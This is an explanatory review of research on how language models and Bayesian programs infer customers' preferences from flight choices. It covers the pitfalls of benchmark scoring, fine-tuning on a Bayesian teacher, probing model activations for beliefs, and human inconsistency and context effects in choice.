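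High-scoring games also tend to have few messages, because asking for help and choosing wrongly both lose points and lead to another message. The average therefore gives a lot of weight to estimates based on little evidence. There were fewer than 25 cases each with five and six messages, so Lin and colleagues combined them. Every game contributes a case with one message, but these longer cases come only from games in which the assistant needed the most help. Comparing results after one message with results after five therefore partly compares different groups of customers.

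### Why scores from different tasks are not comparable

Two agents with equally good estimates can get very different scores if their tests differ, most simply in the number of options per set. Under the same assumptions as the rough calculation above, an agent whose inferred weights point about 52 degrees away from the true ones would score 59% on sets of three flights. By the angle rule for pairs, the same agent would score 71% on sets of two. On sets of more than three, its score would fall below 59% and keep falling as the sets grew.

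Subtracting the chance level only partly solves the problem. The agent covers 39% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on sets of three, and 42% on pairs.

#### Number of features

With more features, the agent has more to learn. Six choices among three flights have only 3⁶ = 729 possible outcomes, far too few to identify one of the 390,625 customers in FlightPref. A message can convey more information than a choice, but many players wrote short messages that mention only one or two features.

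Qiu and colleagues use a version of the task with four features and 624 customers. Their Bayesian Assistant, a program that updates exact probabilities over all 624 and serves as a ceiling for other agents, scores 58% after seeing one choice and 81% after five. The 58% reflects a different amount of knowledge from the similar 59.1% in the study by Lin and colleagues. By the rough calculation, an agent with exactly two correct weights would score about 65% with four features and 53% with eight. When Qiu and colleagues raised the number of features from two to eight, the task became harder even for the Bayesian Assistant.

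#### How the sets are generated

The sets of flights an agent learns from affect its score. A choice between two flights that differ only in price shows how the customer feels about price, while a choice between flights that differ in every way has several possible explanations. Qiu and colleagues tested this by generating 5,000 candidate sets and selecting sets according to how much the customer's choice would raise the probability the Bayesian Assistant gave to the true weights. With the same inference method, the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy after five rounds was almost perfect with highly informative sets and 81% with random sets.

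The score also depends on which pairs of flights are used for testing. The agent that scores 71% on random pairs would score about 82% on the half with the larger differences in true reward, where the customer cares more which flight they get, and about 60% on the other half. A researcher who discarded close calls would therefore report a much higher score than one who kept only close calls.

Ties can make a perfect score impossible. Qiu and colleagues allow only three values for the number of stops and break ties at random. For a customer who cares only about having few stops, three random flights will include a tie for the best in 12 out of 27 cases. An agent with exactly the right weights that also broke ties at random would score about 76% for this customer. Only four of the 624 customers care solely about stops, so the effect on the average is small, but it would be larger in a task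 where most features have only a few values.

#### What the score counts

Scores from the same data can't always be compared. Peng and colleagues took 20 reward functions from FlightPref, along with the messages players had written about them. They split each choice among three flights into two pairwise comparisons and used GPT-4, a language model, to identify which features each message mentioned. They then measured the probability that the learned reward gave to the truly best option.

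An agent that gives the best of three flights a probability of 40% and the others 30% each would score 0.40 on this measure, but its choice would count as correct when measuring held-out accuracy. Under the Boltzmann rule, doubling all the agent's weights would raise the probability of the best flight to about 47% without changing its choice. So the results of Peng and colleagues can show which of their methods learns faster, but not whether any of them beats 59.1%.

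## How well do language models infer a user's preferences?

Without special training, the language models that Qiu and colleagues tested were bad at inferring what a customer wants. After five rounds with a customer, the best of eight models picked the right flight from a new list 58% of the time, which the Bayesian Assistant matches after one round. Training on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations raised three of the smaller models to between 68% and 76%. Further tests showed that a model's choices can be less accurate than its stated preferences, or much more accurate, so a score on choices alone doesn't show what the model has inferred.

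### The test with simulated customers

Qiu and colleagues had each model act as a booking assistant for the 624 simulated customers of the four-feature task. In each of five rounds, the model reads a text description of three flights and recommends one. The customer either confirms the recommendation or names the flight they wanted. The customer never describes their preferences, so the model must infer them from these choices.

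The table gives each model's accuracy on the 100 unseen sets after the first and last rounds.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
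| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

(The B figures give a model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.)

The smallest models scored barely above chance and hardly improved over the last four rounds. Llama 3 70B was the exception, gaining 13 points. By the same rough calculation as for the flight-booking study, an agent that knew one of the four weights exactly and nothing about the others would score about 53%, slightly more than Gemini 1.5 Pro scored.

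Qiu and colleagues changed the test to look for simple explanations of Gemma 2 9B's low accuracy. The model was 39% accurate when they asked it to reason step by step. It was 36% accurate when they replaced the text descriptions of the flights with the underlying numbers, so the wording was not the obstacle. It was 37% accurate after thirty rounds instead of five, which suggests that the problem was not just too few rounds.

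One cause seems to be that models rely on assumptions about what people usually want. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) gives the example of a model that assumes everyone wants the cheapest option. Gemma's scores fit this explanation. Its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for each unit of L2 distance between a customer's weights and the weights Gemma assumed before the conversation, with both sets rescaled. The Bayesian Assistant, which starts without such assumptions, showed no such drop.

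The simulated customers are hard on a model with ordinary assumptions, because they include as many people who like long, expensive flights as people who like short, cheap ones. (The study's 500 real customers had more predictable tastes.)

The Bayesian Assistant achieves the highest expected reward, which isn't quite the same as the highest accuracy, although Qiu and colleagues describe its performance as the best any system could achieve. Suppose the evidence leaves a 60% chance that the customer prefers flight A to flight B by 0.1, and a 40% chance that they prefer B by 0.5. Flight B has the higher expected reward, by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14, so the Bayesian Assistant books it and is right 40% of the time. An agent that booked A would be right 60% of the time, but its average regret would be 0.20 instead of 0.06. A model could therefore score slightly above the Bayesian Assistant's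 81% without inferring preferences any better.

### People in the assistant's role

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 720 people to act as the assistant, 15 for each of 48 simulated customers. Their accuracy in the fifth round was 47%, between the scores of GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the human and model scores aren't directly comparable. The researchers scored people on the flights shown in the rounds, not on the 100 unseen sets. Each person also made a single choice in the fifth round after seeing four of the customer's choices, whereas the models had seen five.

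A closer comparison uses the questionnaire people filled in after each round, rating what they thought the customer wanted. A program that turned these ratings into choices on unseen sets was 45% accurate. The same procedure gave 50% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. People did worse than both models on this measure, but they dealt with only 48 of the 624 customers.

People also relied on shortcuts. One customer strongly preferred early departures, weakly preferred short flights and didn't care about price. In one set, this customer wanted a 6 AM flight for $370, but 60% of the participants chose a 10 PM flight that cost $280. People improved significantly over the five rounds, so they were learning something from the feedback. But the median participant spent only about eight minutes on the task, so these scores may reflect quick guesses more than what people can do when they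 are careful.

### What newer models can do

All eight models are old by the standards of late 2026. Qiu and colleagues leave open how their findings apply to models trained to reason in words before answering. Gemma scored 39% with step-by-step instructions, but this is weak evidence about such models because Gemma never had that training. A model that can run code could list all 624 customers and eliminate those who don't fit the observed choices, which is how the Bayesian Assistant works.

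There don't appear to be published scores for 2026 models on this task, but there are some for related ones. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), models book trips for simulated travelers who state preferences during the conversation. GPT-5.5 sometimes recorded a flight in its first reply, before the traveler had expressed any preference. These choices earned 36.8% of the available credit, compared with 94.5% for its later choices. Across 19 models, only 2.0% of the choices recorded after the first reply were wrong. Current models therefore seem good at choosing for someone who states their preferences, which is easier than working out preferences from a few bookings.

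*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge answers according to a particular user's preferences. The best frontier model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, doesn't exceed 76% in any domain. The benchmark's own oracle is almost always right, so ambiguous questions can't explain most of the shortfall. Larger models don't always do better. The 7-billion-parameter version of the InternLM reward model scores higher than the 20-billion-parameter version in every reported column. Models without access to the user's profile still score above chance, so part of the score doesn't depend on knowing the user.

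The scores of 37% to 58% are for particular models from 2024 and 2025. A 2026 model could do much better, but neither benchmark shows what it would score after watching five flight choices.

### Training on guesses instead of answers

Qiu and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on example texts so that it becomes more likely to respond as the examples do. Each example was a five-round conversation between a customer and an assistant. The researchers compared two kinds of assistant:

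- In oracle teaching, the assistant in the examples already knows the customer's weights and always recommends the right flight.
- In Bayesian teaching, the assistant is the Bayesian Assistant, which starts out knowing nothing about the customer and makes many mistakes in the early rounds.

Both methods used ten conversations for each of the 624 customers. Training took about an hour per model on four specialized processors. The table shows accuracy on unseen sets after five rounds.

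| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant is often wrong, but it works better as a teacher than one that is always right. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because imitating its best guesses teaches a model to stay uncertain and update as evidence arrives.

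In the first round, oracle teaching trains the model to produce the right answer even though nothing in the conversation indicates what the customer wants. In later rounds, the right answer often depends on preferences that the customer's choices haven't revealed yet. By contrast, the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation depends only on information that the model can also see, apart from random tie-breaking, so a model can learn the rule behind it.

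With enough examples, the unpredictable part of the correct answers should average out, and oracle teaching should also produce good inference. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement from adding examples, so a shortage of data may not be the full explanation.

Two further experiments tested other possible reasons for the advantage. Mistakes in training data sometimes stop a model from fitting its examples too closely, so the researchers replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, roughly matching the Bayesian Assistant's error rate over the five rounds. Gemma trained on these examples scored only 45%, which means that the particular mistakes the Bayesian Assistant makes matter.

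The researchers also tested whether training on the Bayesian Assistant's answers worked well only because its uniform prior matched the simulated customers. They replaced that prior with one based on Gemma's own, and then with one based on the opposite of Gemma's. Gemma scored 71% after training with the first and 66% with the second, compared with 76% with the uniform prior and 61% after training on correct answers.

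Training also made the models sensitive to how much a choice reveals about the customer. When the researchers picked especially informative option sets, both trained versions of Gemma did better, and the one trained on the Bayesian Assistant improved more. Untrained Gemma did no better with these sets.

These scores are limited because the same 624 customers appear in both training and the test. A trained model still has to work out which customer it is dealing with, but it may have learned what kinds of customers to expect.

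### Transfer to hotels and shopping

The hotel and shopping tasks that Qiu and colleagues used are a stricter test of what the models learned, because the models got no further training for them.

Each hotel has a price, a rating, a distance to downtown and a list of amenities, so the hotel task is structured much like the flight task. The shopping task is less structured. It uses descriptions of real products in 100 categories, and each simulated customer has a few goals, such as a twin bed with a wood frame that is easy to assemble. There are too many possible preferences to calculate exact probabilities, so the researchers instead trained each model directly on shopping conversations as a reference point.

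| Task and model | Before training | Trained on correct flight answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's flight choices | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% |
| Hotels, Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% | 81% |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% | 81% |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |
| Shopping, Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% |

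The Bayesian Assistant, the reference point for hotels, scores 81% on both hotels and flights. The models trained on its flight choices score about 10 points lower on hotels than on flights. Since exact inference does equally well on both tasks, the drop suggests that some of what the models learned was specific to flights. Most of the improvement still carried over to hotels, which memorizing flight customers can't explain.

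The shopping results are harder to interpret. Gemma and Llama scored well above chance before any training, perhaps because a model can match words in a new product description with words in the descriptions of products the customer chose earlier. Qwen scored 3 points higher with Bayesian teaching than with oracle teaching, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Does a right choice show a right belief?

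A model could choose well because it has inferred the customer's preferences, or because it follows a shortcut that happens to give the same answer. It could also infer the preferences but fail to apply them. To investigate this, Qiu and colleagues asked the models to give probabilities for the customer's possible preferences.

After each round, the customer asks a question such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" The researchers record the probability the model assigns to each answer and convert the answers into reward weights. A program then uses the mean weights to choose a flight, as the Bayesian Assistant does.

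This gives two predictions for every set of flights, the model's own choice and the choice implied by its stated beliefs.

| Model | Accuracy of direct choices | Accuracy from stated beliefs | How often the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before training | 37% | 48% | 46% |
| Gemma, trained on correct answers | 61% | 64% | 76% |
| Gemma, trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 76% | 72% | 81% |
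| Qwen, before training | 37% | 34% | 21% |
| Qwen, trained on correct answers | 53% | 36% | 36% |
| Qwen, trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 68% | 36% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 57% | 53% |

Before training, Gemma would have served customers better by stating their preferences and letting a simple program book the flight. The flight Gemma chose matched the one implied by its stated beliefs about the customer's preferences 46% of the time. Two unrelated predictors with the same accuracies would agree about 34% of the time, if their mistakes fell evenly on the two wrong flights. So Gemma's choices were only weakly connected to its stated beliefs.

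The researchers then gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities in words, so it no longer had to infer anything. It still chose the right flight only 38% of the time. When asked to state the customer's preferences, it gave answers that led to 62% accuracy. Gemma could partly repeat the preferences it had read but could hardly use them to choose a flight.

Training can improve a model's stated beliefs about a user's preferences more than its direct choices for that user. When the researchers trained Gemma only to state the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the preferences, choices based on its stated beliefs were 79% accurate, but its direct choices were only 55% accurate. When they trained it on both preferences and recommendations, accuracy was 79% from stated beliefs and 78% from direct choices.

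Qwen had the opposite problem. After training on the Bayesian Assistant, it chose the right flight 68% of the time, but its stated beliefs were barely better than guessing. So a right choice doesn't show that a model can report the right belief. The method is limited because it treats the model's beliefs about each feature as independent, and Qwen might have given better answers to different questions.

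#### The same split in newer models

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found both kinds of error in recent models. They showed each model data about past cases, and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. Separately, they gave the model the costs of different mistakes and asked it to choose an action. They then divided the model's regret into two parts:

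total regret = belief loss + optimization residual

The belief loss is the regret from taking the action that the model's stated probability implies. The optimization residual is the additional regret from the action the model actually takes, and it can be negative.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a missed event, and the true probability of the event is 30%. Raising the alarm has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and staying silent has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. If the model's stated probability is 15%, staying silent appears to have the lower expected penalty, so the belief loss is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. If the model raises the alarm anyway, the residual is −0.5 and the total regret is zero. A test of its actions alone would miss that its stated probability was half the true value.

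On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors when they reasoned before answering. On harder problems with five features, most of the regret came from wrong beliefs. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 made serious errors even on simple problems, mainly because it chose actions that didn't match its stated probabilities. When Sun and colleagues gave it the probabilities directly, it chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time.

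They also found that training a model only on decisions improved its decisions without a corresponding improvement in its beliefs. Because these problems state the costs, they don't test whether a model can discover what a person wants. But they show that newer models can also fail to act on their beliefs.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A model's answers may poorly reflect the information it has. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore examined the internals of the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained. They focused on Gemma and compared the version trained on the Bayesian Assistant with the version trained on correct answers.

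#### Agreement is not accuracy

The main measure is how often a model recommends the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant. Gemma did so 84% of the time when trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations and 69% of the time when trained on correct answers.

These figures measure agreement with the Bayesian Assistant, not how often the models picked the customer's true favorite. The Bayesian Assistant picked that favorite 81% of the time in this test. A model that agrees with it 84% of the time could, in principle, have an accuracy anywhere from 65% to 97%, depending on whether the Bayesian Assistant is right or wrong in the cases where they disagree. When van Steenkiste and Linzen write that the trained models agree with "mathematical ideals" 80% of the time, they are also reporting agreement with the Bayesian Assistant.

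Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant is still useful because it gives a model credit for making the best guess the evidence allows, even when that guess is wrong. But the Bayesian Assistant assumes that customers always choose their best flight, so one careless choice can permanently rule out a customer's true weights. When Tsvilodub and colleagues made one of the customer's choices random, the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy fell to 68%. With three random choices it fell to 42%, so a model that copied it perfectly would be wrong more often than right. Qiu and colleagues found that Gemma trained on the Bayesian Assistant was more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant itself when customers chose wrongly between 10% and 60% of the time.

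The two versions of Gemma also made different kinds of mistakes. When the version trained on the Bayesian Assistant disagreed with the Assistant, that version gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last choice. For the version trained on correct answers, the figures were 48% and 26%.

The two versions were about equally confident, giving the flight they picked an average probability of 74% and 72%. Qiu and colleagues had measured their accuracy at 76% and 61%, on somewhat different tests. The second version, which was trained on correct answers, therefore seems to be overconfident, while the first version's confidence is about right on average.

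#### Reading beliefs from activations

Tsvilodub and colleagues used linear probes to look for beliefs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted on many examples to predict some quantity from those activations. These probes were fitted to predict the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities for each of the customer's preferences.

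The researchers scored the probes by KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. A probe that always gave equal probability to the five possible weights would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. Probes of the Gemma model trained on the Bayesian Assistant scored 0.25, and probes of the Gemma model trained on correct answers scored 0.40. Probes of untrained Gemma scored close to the equal-probability level.

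Both kinds of training gave Gemma information about the customer that resembles the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs, and Bayesian teaching gave it more. The beliefs became readable in the model's middle layers. They also stayed the same when the researchers changed the order of the customer's choices, as Bayes' rule requires.

#### Changing and swapping beliefs

A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's choices. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs and watched what happened to the recommendations:

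1. They collected 500 conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant was most confident of a particular preference, for instance that the customer wants short flights.
2. They averaged Gemma's activations over these conversations to get a typical pattern for that belief.
3. They blended the pattern into Gemma's activations during a different conversation, across eight layers and several dozen words or parts of words.
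4. They checked whether Gemma's recommendation changed in the cases where the Bayesian Assistant's would change, and stayed the same in the others.

The score is the average of the success rates for these two kinds of cases, so a model that never changes its recommendation gets 50%. Gemma trained on the Bayesian Assistant scored 77%, and Gemma trained on correct answers scored 52%. Blending in a random pattern of the same size had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that the first model uses its beliefs when it chooses, and that the second mostly doesn't. When the change failed in the first model, the recommendation usually didn't move at all, especially if the new belief was close to the old one.

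The researchers also moved beliefs between the two models. Patterns from the model trained on the Bayesian Assistant raised the score of the model trained on correct answers from 52% to 61%. Moving patterns the other way lowered the Bayesian-trained model's score from 77% to 61%. Better beliefs therefore helped the model trained on correct answers but did not close the gap, so that model also seems to make less use of its beliefs.

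Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested how Gemma combines the customer's choices, by blocking some of the information flow inside the version trained on the Bayesian Assistant. When they forced it to pass a running belief from one round to the next, agreement fell from 84% to 56%. When they let it use all the earlier choices at once but blocked other routes, agreement fell only to 68%. Gemma seems to go back over the whole conversation for each recommendation, whereas the Bayesian Assistant updates its beliefs round by round.

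#### Information the model held but did not use

In the last experiment, the researchers used probes to read the model's beliefs, then applied the Bayesian Assistant's rule to those beliefs to choose a flight, instead of having the model choose.

| Model | Agreement of its own choices | Agreement when the exact rule uses its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 84% | 86% |
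| Gemma, trained on correct answers | 69% | 78% |

The exact rule hardly improved on the first model's choices, so those choices were already nearly as good as the model's beliefs allowed. The rule added 9 points for the model trained on correct answers, so that model had useful information about the customer that it wasn't using in its recommendations.

The exact rule also reduces the gap between the two models from 15 points to 8, so roughly half of the advantage of Bayesian teaching came from better beliefs and the rest from better use of them. This split is approximate because a linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

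Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the information goes unused because of noise elsewhere in the computation, such as in how the model represents the available flights. The training may also contribute. Correct answers depend partly on preferences the customer hasn't revealed yet, so even an accurate belief often fails to predict them. Training on these answers therefore does less to connect the model's beliefs to its choices than training it to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, whose recommendations always follow from the evidence.

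Llama showed the same pattern, gaining 3 points from the exact rule after Bayesian teaching and 10 after training on correct answers. Qwen did not show this pattern. It gained 7 and 6 points respectively, and changing its beliefs had almost no effect on its recommendations, even after Bayesian teaching.

When the exact rule used beliefs read from the activations of Qwen trained on the Bayesian Assistant, it agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 80% of the time. When Qiu and colleagues instead asked this model what the customer wanted, its answers led to the right flight only 36% of the time. Judged by those answers alone, Qwen would seem to have learned almost nothing about the customer, even though its activations held much of the information.

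## What changes when the preferences belong to real people?

With real people, nobody knows the true reward, so researchers have to judge an agent against what people say they want or what they choose. These often differ. When Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to rate their own preferences and then choose flights, the ratings predicted only 60% of the choices. An untrained model that had learned nothing about the individual did about as well by guessing common tastes. To interpret an agent's score, we therefore need to know how consistent people's choices are and how well an agent could do knowing only average preferences. People also depart from the usual choice models in systematic ways, which can lead an agent to infer the wrong reward.

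### People choosing their own flights

Qiu and colleagues recruited the 500 people online to play the customer. Each person rated their preferences for departure time, duration, stops and price on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings into reward weights. The person then picked one flight from each of five sets of three. The researchers told participants to follow their ratings when choosing and required them to think for at least 30 seconds before each choice.

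The assistants tried to predict each choice from the ones before it. The trained models and the Bayesian Assistant improved from round to round, but they all did much worse than they had with simulated customers. The models trained on the Bayesian Assistant again did better than those trained on correct answers, and also did better than the Bayesian Assistant.

The researchers attribute the lower scores to people's inconsistency. In 60% of cases, people chose the flight that their own ratings implied they should, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

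Some of the mismatches may come from the ratings instead of the choices. A person who strongly dislikes both high prices and stops, but cares twice as much about price, might rate both at 1, which gives them equal weights. By the angle rule, those weights would pick the wrong flight in about 10% of pairs even if the person chose perfectly. Haste probably contributed too. The median participant finished the task in about five minutes, including two and a half minutes of required thinking time.

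About 40% of the participants made choices that matched their ratings in at least four of the five sets. All the models predicted these people better, and trained Gemma's lead over untrained Gemma grew. But five choices are too few to identify consistent people reliably. If everyone had the same 60% chance of a match in each set, about 34% would get four or five matches by luck.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on 100 new sets of flights, where the correct answer was the flight that the person's ratings implied was best. The models still learned from the person's actual choices. Gemma trained on the Bayesian Assistant finished with the highest accuracy. Untrained Gemma started out more accurate than the others but got worse as it saw more of the person's choices.

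### Guessing what most people like

Untrained Gemma had scored 37% with the simulated customers, barely above chance. With real people it scored about 60% from the start and didn't improve as it learned more about them.

The likely reason is that real people have predictable tastes. For example, most participants said they preferred cheap flights. Qiu and colleagues checked this by testing untrained Gemma only on simulated customers whose preferences matched those the participants had stated. Its accuracy was again around 60%. These simulated customers always chose their best flight, so the higher score came from the kind of preferences they had.

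The researchers also asked two models what they assumed about a customer before seeing any choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers indicated a preference for cheap, short and early flights. Gemma's mostly indicated no preference, except a moderate one for fewer stops. Gemma's answers only partly fit the explanation, although a model's stated assumptions may differ from the ones it uses to choose.

Random guessing is a reasonable baseline for the simulated customers because their opposite tastes cancel out, so the average weight on every feature is zero. With real people, random guessing is too easy to beat. A better baseline is an agent that uses the average person's preferences to choose for everyone in the test. Researchers can build one by fitting a single set of weights to the choices of people outside the test.

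Suppose every customer has a weight of −1 on price, and customers are split evenly among weights of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on stops. An agent that uses −1 for price and 0 for stops with everyone chooses correctly on 85% of pairs for customers who care about stops and on 100% for the rest. It averages 90% without having learned anything about any individual. An agent that scores 92% on this test has therefore gained only 2 of the 10 percentage points available from learning about individuals.

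The earlier baseline, which uses the weights of another person chosen at random, would score about 87% in this example, so the same agent would appear to gain 5 points from personalization instead of 2. The average is harder to beat because its errors are smaller for most people.

The Bayesian Assistant begins with a uniform prior, so its first guess for a real person is no better than chance. If its prior were based on the tastes of earlier customers, it could match the average-person baseline immediately and use the new customer's choices to learn how that customer differs from the average.

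### How inconsistency limits the score

If people sometimes choose against their own preferences, even an agent that knows those preferences exactly will fail to predict some of their choices. Suppose that people choose the flight their ratings imply 60% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other two at random. If an agent's accuracy against the ratings is a, then:

accuracy on actual choices = 0.6 × a + 0.2 × (1 − a)

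The second term covers the cases where the agent and the person both depart from the ratings and happen to pick the same flight.

| Accuracy against the ratings | Accuracy on actual choices |
|---|---|
| 33% | 33% |
| 61% | 44% |
| 76% | 50% |
| 100% | 60% |

Under these assumptions a perfect agent scores 60%, and differences between agents shrink to 40% of their size. Gemma scored 61% and 76% with simulated customers after the two kinds of training, and that 15-point gap would shrink to 6 points. A small difference between two agents on real choices can therefore reflect a much larger difference in how well they inferred the person's preferences.

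However, real people's departures from their ratings can't have been purely random. Untrained Gemma scored about 60%, which in this calculation would require perfect knowledge of each person's ratings. When people departed from their ratings, they must often have chosen flights that Gemma predicted they would like. An agent could then score above 60% by learning what people actually choose, including how their choices differ from their ratings.

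### How often people change their answers

A better way to find the ceiling is to give people the same choice again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They showed people pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list and number of child dependents.

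The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the features and patients so that people wouldn't remember the repeated pairs.

On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and less consistent when the features were more divided between the two. An agent that makes a fixed prediction for each person and pair could therefore be right at most 80% to 94% of the time on these pairs, by always predicting the person's usual answer.

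The real ceiling is probably somewhat lower. Each person saw a repeated pair only six to ten times, and someone answering by coin flip would still seem to give a "usual" answer 62% to 66% of the time. Keswani and colleagues also analyzed only those of their 1,410 initial participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Less careful people would presumably change their answers more often.

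The ceiling on accuracy also varies from person to person. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier, smaller study of repeated choices, people gave their usual answer to controversial questions between 50% and 100% of the time. Only 5 of 52 participants never changed an answer. An agent that scored 75% would be doing poorly for those five, but no agent could reliably score that high for someone who answers at random.

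These studies concern moral choices between two options, so their figures don't apply directly to choosing among three flights. Because Qiu and colleagues didn't measure how often participants would repeat a choice, we can't tell how much of the 40% mismatch in their study came from people who would have chosen differently on another day and how much from ratings that described their tastes badly.

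Some changes in a person's answers are more than noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that a person's models agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Some people came to rely on fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random. An agent should follow a real change of mind but ignore a change caused by tiredness.

Both kinds of change make people harder to predict. The error rate was 5% to 16% higher for people with unstable answers and fitted models than for people with stable answers and models, and it rose over time for the unstable group. This rise won't show up in a study whose held-out choices were made on the same day as its training choices. A test of how well an agent will serve someone a month after training should use choices made at that time.

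### Learning from inconsistent choices

Inconsistent choices also mislead an agent learning from them. Qiu and colleagues studied this with simulated customers who had a fixed probability of choosing a flight other than their best one. They compared three versions of Gemma with the Bayesian Assistant at different error rates.

All of them became less accurate as the error rate rose, and the Bayesian Assistant was overtaken by the Gemma model trained on its recommendations. That model stayed ahead up to an error rate of 60%, close to the 67% expected of a customer who picks among three flights at random.

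The Bayesian Assistant does badly here because its choice model allows no errors, so a single mistaken choice permanently rules out the customer's true weights. With an error rate of 10%, the chance that all five choices are correct is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the assistant rules out the true weights in about four conversations out of ten. With an error rate of 40%, which would match how often participants departed from their ratings, it does so in 92% of conversations.

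A small change to the choice model would fix this. If the program assumed that customers pick their best flight 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, a mistaken choice would make the true weights 18 times less likely relative to weights that fit the choice. A later choice could reverse that.

Gemma beat a Bayesian program that made the wrong assumption about its customers, so its advantage doesn't show that a language model can beat Bayesian inference in general. Gemma probably tolerates customers' mistakes better because it only approximates the program's updates, so a single choice doesn't completely rule anything out. That tolerance is still useful, since designers rarely know how often their customers will make mistakes.

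### When a third option changes the choice

Random errors reduce accuracy, but they tend to cancel out as evidence accumulates. Some departures from the usual choice models are systematic. In a context effect, a person's choice between two options depends on which other options are in the set.

In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues give an example with two sightseeing trips, both with free coffee. Suppose 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. The organizer then adds a second London trip that is identical except that it has no free coffee. This option is dominated, meaning another option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Nobody has a reason to take it, but the share of people choosing London with coffee rises to 40%.

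The Boltzmann rule can't produce this result. Under the rule, a new option lowers the probability of every existing one, so London with coffee would fall from 30% to somewhere between 23% and 30%. Assuming that each person has a fixed reward and always takes the best option can't explain the result either. Someone who switches from Paris to London with coffee prefers Paris in the first set and London with coffee in the second. A fixed reward gives the same ranking in both sets, so an agent that always picks the option with the highest inferred reward must get one of the two choices wrong.

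Researchers have observed such reversals in individuals as well as in group averages. De Peuter and colleagues note that the reversals occur in many kinds of tasks, including visual judgments, and in other species such as jays and honeybees.

The conditions for this effect are common in random test sets. If a customer cares about all four flight features and the features are independent, about 23% of sets of three contain a flight that is worse in every respect than one of the others but not than the third. This figure doesn't measure how often real customers would change their choice in these sets.

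#### Stable preferences with noisy comparisons

Some researchers took context effects as evidence that people have no stable preferences. If that were right, there would be no true reward for an agent to infer. De Peuter and colleagues instead build on a psychological model by Howes and colleagues, in which preferences are stable but people are unsure how good each option is. The model works as follows:

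1. The person forms a rough estimate of each option's value, with some random error.
2. The person also compares the options feature by feature and notices which is better, again with occasional errors.
3. The person combines both kinds of information and picks the option with the highest expected value.

The traveler in the example isn't sure how much either trip is worth to them. London with coffee clearly beats another option, which is mild evidence that it is a good trip. There is no similar evidence for Paris because the options don't include a worse Paris trip. The traveler's underlying reward stays the same, but the extra option changes their estimate of it.

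The exact calculations are too slow for inferring preferences, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate them. They then compared several choice models on four sets of human choices:

- choices among three hotels, in sets designed to produce context effects
- choices about which of two voting districts is more compact
- choices among six hypothetical cars with 21 features
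- choices among three rental properties, also designed to cover many context effects

The table shows how badly each model fitted the choices. Each score adds up a penalty for each choice, and the penalty is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the option the person picked. Lower scores are better, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Choices | Boltzmann rule | Weights that shift with the option set | Noisy comparisons | Noisy comparisons with shifting weights |
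|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
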